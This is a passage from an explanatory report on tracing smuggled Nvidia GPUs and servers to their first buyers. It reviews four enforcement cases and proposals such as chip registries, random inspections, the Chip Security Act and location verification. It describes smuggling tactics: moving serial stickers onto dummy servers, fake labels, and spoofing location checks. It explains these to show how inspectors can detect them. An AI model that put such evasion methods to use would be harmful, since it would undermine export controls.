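AsiaOne reported on 30 November that Gigabyte had traced the serial numbers to its shipments. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report from the same day, says Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack reportedly found in China was the one it had shipped. Both reports can be true, because matching a serial number to a shipment doesn't establish where the rack is now. According to 黃, Gigabyte said it could not yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai. It was checking its internal systems against customs documents and had asked the customer for proof of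 where the rack went.

The filing could contain a genuine serial number even if the rack was somewhere else, because a dishonest borrower could copy the number from a photograph or packing list and pledge a rack it didn't have. Nobody has reported evidence of this, and a bank lending $14 million would probably want to see the collateral. If the Malaysian customer still has the rack, it could settle the question quickly by letting Gigabyte inspect it.

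The $14 million loan is also oddly large, since it would buy four or five racks at roughly $3 million each. Higher prices for smuggled hardware in China could explain part of the difference, and Shuoyao may also have pledged other equipment. The loan figure may need checking, since Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) says the site left it out of an earlier story because outlets disagreed about it.

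It is also unclear how many serial numbers Gigabyte matched, because some reports mention one and others several. If Gigabyte checked only the rack's serial number, the match doesn't cover the removable trays that hold the GPUs.

Most of the hardware listed at the site has no published trace. The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 GPUs in documents for a separate loan. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Much of it was listed at the same data centre. A $3 million rack would be about 1 percent of that total. An outsider needs a serial number to trace any of the rest, because a description such as "32 H200 servers" fits many sellers' stock.

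After Gigabyte's press conference, it was still unknown who the customer was, how the rack left Malaysia, and whether Megaspeed was involved. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Trade data show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit, but Bloomberg has said it has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment to the Shanghai site. Shuoyao describes its relationship with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

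The US government may already have the customer's name. Gigabyte says it had US export permission for the shipment, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). The licence application should name the recipient, but Gigabyte hasn't published the licence. The company said on 30 November that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it.

### The TSMC die in a Huawei processor

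In 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made, although US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US Department of Commerce.

A laboratory can often tell which foundry made a die by examining details such as the size and spacing of its transistors under a microscope, but these details don't identify the customer. TSMC could identify the customer because it makes each die from a set of masks, the stencils for the circuit pattern, which it produces for a particular customer's order. It could therefore compare the die's pattern with its customers' designs without a serial number or die ID.

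In October 2024, Reuters reported that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency mining company Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

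A circuit pattern is a batch mark that a very large number of dies can share. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's order. The pattern could still identify the buyer because TSMC had made the whole batch for one customer, as with ammunition from a lot that went to a single recipient. The same method would not help trace a smuggled H100, because its pattern would lead only to Nvidia.

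The match does not show how the dies got from Sophgo's order to Huawei's processor, because the design is the same on every die. Sophgo might have supplied them knowingly, sold them to an intermediary, or lost control of them in some other way. A die ID containing the lot and wafer might have helped TSMC find the delivery date and address for that particular die, but no public account mentions such an ID.

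The US government acted without waiting for a court to answer these questions. In November 2024, it ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on the Entity List, an administrative decision that doesn't establish what Sophgo knew. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

In October 2025, TechInsights also found TSMC-made dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next accelerator. TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be from the production identified in 2024. The circuit pattern can't confirm this, because a die made before the cut-off looks the same as one made after it. TSMC's production records would show when it last made the design.

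### Labels on dummy servers

In March 2026, US authorities arrested Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor for Supermicro. Prosecutors charged him and the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, over a scheme to divert Nvidia-powered servers to China. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) puts the scheme's value at $2.5 billion.

Prosecutors allege that servers with H200 and B200 GPUs went from the US to a shell company in Southeast Asia and then to customers in China (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). To hide the servers' absence from inspectors, the defendants allegedly set up non-working replicas. Surveillance footage allegedly shows Ting-Wei Sun and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers, which they then put on the replicas.

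An inspector who compared those stickers with a list of the servers sold to the shell company would have found every serial number. The numbers were genuine and the list was accurate, but the stickers were on the wrong objects. Patel says the stickers came off shipping documents. If so, the real servers could have kept the labels on their chassis, and the same serial numbers would have existed in two countries at once.

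Almost any electronic check would expose a replica that doesn't work. The easiest is to connect the machine to power and a network cable and read its serial number from the management controller. A replica with no working electronics won't return one. The inspector doesn't need to start the GPUs or connect their cooling.

A more careful smuggler could use a real chassis and motherboard without the expensive GPUs. The controller would respond to queries, and someone could have changed its serial number to match the sticker. To detect this dummy, the inspector would have to start the server and list the GPUs. The table shows which checks would catch this dummy and one with cheaper GPUs, assuming the inspector starts the server from a clean disk.

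| Check | Non-working replica | Working server without GPUs | Working server with cheaper GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sticker | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Ask the controller for the server's serial | Caught | Missed if somebody rewrote it | Missed if somebody rewrote it |
| List the GPUs with nvidia-smi | Caught | Caught | Caught, because the model is wrong |
| Compare the GPU serials with the build record | Caught | Caught | Caught |
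| Ask each GPU for a signed reply | Caught | Caught | Caught |

A power meter would also help, because eight H200 modules can together draw up to 5.6 kilowatts under load, which is hard to fake in a server without them.

Testing every server would take a long time, since $2.5 billion would buy more than 8,000 at about $300,000 each. Inspectors can test a sample instead, as long as they choose which servers to switch on, because the owner could avoid the dummies. If half of 100 servers were dummies, testing five at random would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten were dummies, testing 20 would give about a 90 percent chance.

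The inspector also needs the build record, or signed replies saved before delivery. A working H200 server borrowed from another data centre for the day would pass the first three checks, and only a comparison with one of these records would show that it was the wrong server.

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods, conspiring to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026) lists the same four counts, and MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* cites newly unsealed court documents. The plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due in November but will start in March 2027, because the defence disclosed that Supermicro had received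 a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant.

The public accounts don't give a destination for each of the real servers. Supermicro could use the serial numbers from the stickers to look up which GPUs it had installed in those servers, and investigators could then search for the GPUs by number.

### GPUs sold as SANDKYAN

The people who allegedly made the dummy servers needed Supermicro's serial numbers to stay visible, but an earlier case allegedly involved hiding Nvidia's name. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a criminal complaint accuses Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen who owns a technology company in New York, of having workers replace the Nvidia labels on GPUs with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN.

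The complaint alleges that Gong's associates obtained the GPUs through intermediaries and straw purchasers, people who buy goods for someone else while pretending to be the real customer. They allegedly claimed that the GPUs were for customers in the US or in countries to which exports didn't require a licence. Workers in several American warehouses relabelled the GPUs and prepared them for export with paperwork describing them as generic computer parts.

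The false label and the false paperwork supported each other. A customs officer who opened a crate of "generic computer parts" and saw Nvidia labels would have an obvious reason to stop it. An unknown brand is less suspicious at a glance, though anyone who researched it would find no product pages or warranty database, because the company doesn't exist.

The Department of Justice's announcement mentions wire transfers, falsified shipping papers and goods that federal authorities had detained, but it doesn't describe a trace from any identifier. Investigators could have started the detained GPUs and read the serial numbers that Nvidia stored on the boards. Nvidia's records would probably have led to a server maker or distributor, whose own records might have led to a straw purchaser. Investigators would have needed to look past that purchaser, but in this case they could have subpoenaed the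 purchaser, as an American buyer, and asked who supplied the money.

The smugglers also seem to have needed a way to identify the GPUs despite the false labels. Benlin Yuan, the chief executive of an IT services company in Virginia, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China. How the inspectors checked the GPUs isn't public, but if they could recognise the real product under a SANDKYAN label, a trained customs officer probably could too.

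In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, the company that ordered GPUs from Lenovo, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in the wider investigation. Hsu and others had falsified the shipping paperwork. As far as the department's account shows, the pleas don't cover the alleged relabelling with SANDKYAN labels, which appear only in the complaint against Gong.

| Defendant | Case | Status |
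|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | Export of H100s and H200s | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; Hsu's sentencing set for 18 February 2026 |
| Gong | SANDKYAN relabelling | Charged with conspiring to smuggle; in custody in December 2025 |
| Yuan | Inspection of relabelled GPUs | Charged with conspiring to violate export controls; in custody in December 2025 |
| Sun | Diversion of Supermicro servers | Pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 |
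| Liaw | Diversion of Supermicro servers | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |

### How the cases compare

| Case | Identifier | Record consulted | Where the trace ended | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai rack | Serial number in a loan filing | Warranty database, then Gigabyte's shipping records | Unnamed Malaysian customer | The customer's name and the route to China |
| TSMC die | Circuit pattern | TSMC's customer designs | Sophgo | How the dies reached Huawei |
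| Dummy servers | Serial number stickers | Presumably a list of servers sold | At the replicas, if inspectors relied on the stickers | Where each real server went |
| SANDKYAN | None made public | Shipping papers and bank transfers | Straw purchasers and US warehouses | The GPUs' serial numbers and first buyers |

Of the four cases, the Shanghai rack is the only one in which a serial number is publicly known to have led to a sale. That number came from a document whose author needed it to be right, but the stickers in the two criminal cases were held by people who allegedly wanted to mislead inspectors. How far to trust a printed number therefore depends largely on who could have changed it and what they stood to gain. Insurance policies and repair invoices might be as useful as loan filings, because the owner of a smuggled server loses out if the number on them is wrong.

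Bloomberg's reporters could trace the hardware as far as Gigabyte because the number in the filing was in a warranty database. The label changes in the US cases would not have affected a die ID, but the reporters would have had nowhere to look one up.

The warranty database identified the maker, but only the maker could identify the buyer. TSMC and Gigabyte both found a match in their own records. TSMC reported its suspicions to the US government, and Sophgo's name became public through the press. Gigabyte publicly named the country the rack went to, but not the buyer. Many companies in Malaysia buy servers, so the country alone is not enough for an outside investigator to identify the buyer. For an official with access to licence applications, "a GB300 sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025" may be enough to find the right file.

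A manufacturer's answer to a trace request also depends on honest staff and genuine documents. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that they include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. If the allegations are true, either company could have based its answer to a trace request on a forged document, or the request could have reached someone involved in the scheme.

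In a regulatory notice on 4 December 2026, Nvidia said it was re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments*). It also disclosed that staff had not escalated hotline reports. This is a reason to compare Nvidia's serial number records with those of server makers and customs authorities, though it doesn't mean that Nvidia's records are wrong.

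These four cases can't show how often traces succeed. A reporter who enters a serial number and gets no result has nothing to publish, and a manufacturer that ignores a trace request rarely makes the news. Conflict Armament Research can report a response rate for weapons because it also counts failed requests, but nobody has published a similar count for AI hardware.

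## What would make first-buyer traces more dependable?

Most accelerators already carry identifiers good enough for a trace. The records are the weak point because they are private, divided among several companies and rarely updated after the first sale. Manufacturers could close some of these gaps by linking numbers they already assign. Researchers and US lawmakers have proposed going further, with registries of chip owners, random inspections and software that checks where a chip is.

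### Linking the numbers in build records

The cheapest improvement is better record-keeping, which needs no new technology. BIS could require manufacturers, as a condition of an export licence, to save one linked record for each GPU, containing its die ID, board serial, baseboard serial, server serial, buyer and date of sale. Nvidia would supply the link between the die ID and the board serial, and the server maker would supply the rest. A server maker could collect most of the GPU data by saving the output of nvidia-smi during its final factory test.

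Storage would cost almost nothing. At 500 bytes per entry, records for 10 million GPUs would take up 5 gigabytes. Keeping the entries correct after repairs is harder, so a useful rule would require anyone who replaces a module under warranty to add the old and new serials. It would also need to require keeping records for longer than the usual five years, because a GPU can still be in use after that.

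With these links, an investigator who found a loose GPU from the seized server could trace its die ID to reseller B by asking Nvidia and then server maker A. The trace would reach operator C only if B kept similar records.

A durable, unique code on each GPU package would help trace a GPU that no longer starts and whose die ID nobody can read. Packaging companies already offer such codes. If Nvidia stored the code with the die ID and the board serial, a mismatch between package and board would also reveal that the GPU had been moved to another board. A forger could grind the code off, but a replacement code would have to match the die ID in Nvidia's records.

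### Registries that follow the owner

A registry would keep the sales history in one place and include resales. The entry for one of the seized GPUs would show it passing from Nvidia to A, then to B, then to C, with the date of each transfer. If C had sold the GPU without reporting the sale, C would still be the registered owner and would have to explain where the GPU went.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a worldwide "chip owner directory" to let governments check that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. An international group of governments would count the chips at the factories, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Each company that then handled the wafers, dies or packages would be accountable for what it had received. Once a chip reached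 its final owner, the directory would list its unique ID with the owner's name, and owners would report resales and damage.

The directory would list each chip under an ID burned into it. To trace a chip to its first buyer, the directory would also have to keep old entries when the chip changed hands, because a list of only current owners would no longer show the first buyer after the first resale.

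Fist and Grunewald proposed a narrower registry in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. BIS would run the registry and collect the data from exporters under a licence that the agency would normally grant. Owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. The proposal doesn't specify which ID to use, but inspectors would read it with a plug-in scanner, which implies an electronic ID.

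Because this registry covers only exports, it would miss a GPU that a smuggler bought inside the United States and shipped out with false paperwork. Hao Global's order from Lenovo looked like that kind of domestic sale. A registry that started with Nvidia's sale would at least contain the GPU's ID and its American buyer.

A registry could also use the die ID as its permanent key, because that ID stays with the GPU, and list the board and server serials as details that can change during repairs.

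Chipmakers may need a reason to cooperate. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests that BIS apply lighter export restrictions to chips with security features that help the agency oversee them. BIS could also apply lighter restrictions to a manufacturer whose sales records met a set standard.

### How random inspections would work

An owner who has smuggled a GPU has no reason to report it, so somebody has to check the registry against the hardware. As with the dummy servers, a random sample is enough to reveal a large gap. If a fraction *f* of the registered GPUs is missing and an inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about:

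1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the registry lists 10,000 GPUs at one operator and 200 of them, or 2 percent, are missing. Each random check has a 98 percent chance of landing on a GPU that is still there, so the chance that 100 checks find nothing missing is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The inspector therefore has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one missing GPU. Raising that to 95 percent takes 149 checks. If only 50 GPUs were missing, 100 checks would have a 39 percent chance of finding one.

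Large gaps are much easier to find. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported GPUs were missing, ten random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing GPU. But the inspector would need a list of all 136,000 to draw from.

CNAS uses the same formula in reverse to find how many inspections the whole world would need. With *S* registered chips, *N* of them smuggled and a desired confidence *p*, the number is:

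ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of 1 million chips are smuggled, this gives 229 inspections for 90 percent confidence. Detecting smuggling on that scale within any six-month period would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. For 10 million chips, the paper gives about 5,000 a year, as does ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban*.

The threshold of 10,000 now looks low, since Grunewald and Fist's later median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If that many registered chips were missing for a year and BIS checked one in 2,000, it should expect about 70 failed inspections. It would be hard to explain that many failures as a few lost parts, though a single one might be an honest mistake.

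Every two weeks, BIS would draw IDs from the registry and tell the owners to mail those chips to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices. The deadline would be too short for a chip to come back from China. Staff would check the ID, look for tampering, confirm where the parcel came from and return the chip within a day or two. If a chip didn't arrive, BIS could investigate the current and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

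Mailing chips in for inspection has become less practical since 2023, because the owner of a Blackwell rack might have to send a whole tray of GPUs. Inspecting racks on site may be easier. Either way, inspectors should read the ID electronically, because defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly moved genuine stickers to dummy servers.

The inspections Shavit proposes would also start by matching a chip's ID to the directory, which shows that the owner hasn't secretly resold it. They would require many more samples, about 232,000 a year for 10 million chips, because inspectors would be looking for evidence of a single large training run. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

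A sample drawn from a registry can't include unregistered GPUs. Shavit's factory counts would help because they give an independent total to compare with the registry. Inspectors could also record every GPU they find in a data centre and look for IDs missing from the registry.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require checks on exported AI chips after their sale. The version introduced in May 2025 would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, which is close to a registry.

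The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques already feasible at enactment.

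Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as options for the bill's mechanism, so it need not be a tracker. An attestation here is a company's own statement, not a signed reply from a GPU. The bill's value for tracing depends heavily on which options Commerce would choose. An inventory of every GPU's serial number would give investigators records to search, but a company's statement that all its chips were in place would not.

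Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random. An operator who knows the audit date could borrow hardware for the day or move it between sites. Commerce could fix this in its own rules, since "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise audits.

By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill, and that House and Senate leaders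 had already agreed.

House Republicans then published the text of the defence bill, dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes the bill's limits on chip exports to China but doesn't mention the Chip Security Act. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill.

One of those limits could affect record-keeping. Under it, shipments of certain chips to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. To apply the limit, sellers would have to know where chips end up, which a record of the first buyer often doesn't show.

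### What location checks add

A location check can extend a trace beyond the first sale by linking a specific GPU to a rough location on a given date. Suppose one of the seized GPUs had sent a signed reply from near Kuala Lumpur every day until 3 June and then stopped replying. Investigators would know when to start looking for a shipment and could ask who was operating the GPU at the time, though a lack of replies alone wouldn't prove diversion.

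The usual way to check a GPU's location is to measure how long it takes to reply to a request. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a signed reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a request, the GPU can't be more than 200 kilometres away. If the request were forwarded to a GPU in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. The measured time includes the time the GPU spends signing, so an accurate estimate requires signing to be fast or take a predictable amount of time.

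An owner can delay a GPU's reply but can't make it travel faster, so the GPU can appear farther away than it is but not closer. The exception is when somebody has extracted the GPU's secret key and is using another machine nearby to sign replies.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the tool is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but perhaps not Singapore from data centres just across the strait in Malaysia. The tool also can't show who is using the GPU.

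Nvidia already has software for this, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone is recorded as importing. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

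Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained what happens to operators that refuse, though one possible penalty is being denied partner status.

The older Hopper GPUs can sign statements, but according to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. If so, the tool can't give the same assurance about Hopper's H100s and H200s, which feature in most of the known smuggling cases.

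| Proposal | Key identifier | Who reports | When the record changes | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's directory | ID burned into the chip | Manufacturers, then owners | At each handover, resale or loss | Random inspections |
| CNAS registry | Chip ID, probably electronic | Exporters, then owners | At export, resale, loss or destruction | Random draw every two weeks |
| Chip Security Act | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | At each audit, statement or signal | Possibly periodic audits |
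| Fleet Intelligence | GPU's signed identity, where supported | Operator's software | While the software is running | US government audits |

Fleet Intelligence doesn't identify the first buyer. For that, Nvidia would have to match the identity the software reports to its own sales records.

### Objections and replies

A registry would be commercially sensitive, because competitors could use it to see how many GPUs each buyer had bought. The government could keep the entries confidential, as it does with US export filings. Some operators already disclose more than a registry would need. According to a report by The Information, Nvidia now requires neoclouds to provide customer lists before it allocates GPUs (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

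Companies could also submit hashes instead of the identifiers themselves, and an investigator who had a GPU could hash its identifier and search for the result. Hashing wouldn't protect 13-digit board serials, because a computer making a trillion guesses a second could try them all in ten seconds. It would protect the 64-bit die ID much better.

Inspections may cost less than expected. CNAS estimates that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full programme about $11 million a year, mostly for staff. Data centres would have to swap out one chip in 2,000 each year, which CNAS estimates is 10 to 100 times fewer than they already replace because of hardware failures. These estimates date from 2023 and assume that owners can send individual chips by post, so inspecting racks on site would cost more.

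Exporters worry more about lost sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that some form of location checking is feasible.

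Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, have argued that better verification would increase chip sales by speeding up export approvals. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) notes that they develop location technology and would benefit from the bill against AI chip smuggling. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin he feared that new export rules would delay honest customers, but said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval.

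The privacy risk is fairly small if a registry covers only data centre hardware, since most owners are companies. Shavit's plan leaves out consumer GPUs, and CNAS would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer. Smugglers could exploit that exemption by splitting their orders, although they would need 1,250 purchases to get 10,000 GPUs.

The fear of backdoors is more serious because it can affect whether customers buy the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors or "kill switches", which disable a chip remotely, would help hackers and hostile governments. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls.

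A registry with physical inspections avoids this problem because it uses IDs the chips already have and adds no way to control the chips. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can examine its code, but it is no longer really optional for a neocloud that must run it to buy GPUs. For parts of the chip that customers can't examine, Shavit recommends open designs for the security hardware, so governments that distrust the manufacturer can look for backdoors themselves.

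None of these measures would automatically cover hardware that has already left the factory. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might not be able to locate the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by then, and the number sold has since grown into the millions. Nvidia and server makers could add past sales to a registry from their existing records, which would identify many first buyers but few later owners. BIS could also require owners to register their GPUs before they can get new ones or official repairs. Most smuggled GPUs would still go unregistered by their owners, but an investigator who found one could at least look up its original sale.

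Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme are harder still to trace. China is unlikely to give a US registry the IDs of Huawei's accelerators, so an investigator who finds one of these chips would depend on Huawei's own records. Monitoring factories could help when a chip designer outside the scheme uses a foundry inside it, as in the TSMC case. A record of each wafer's delivery might then show where the dies went.
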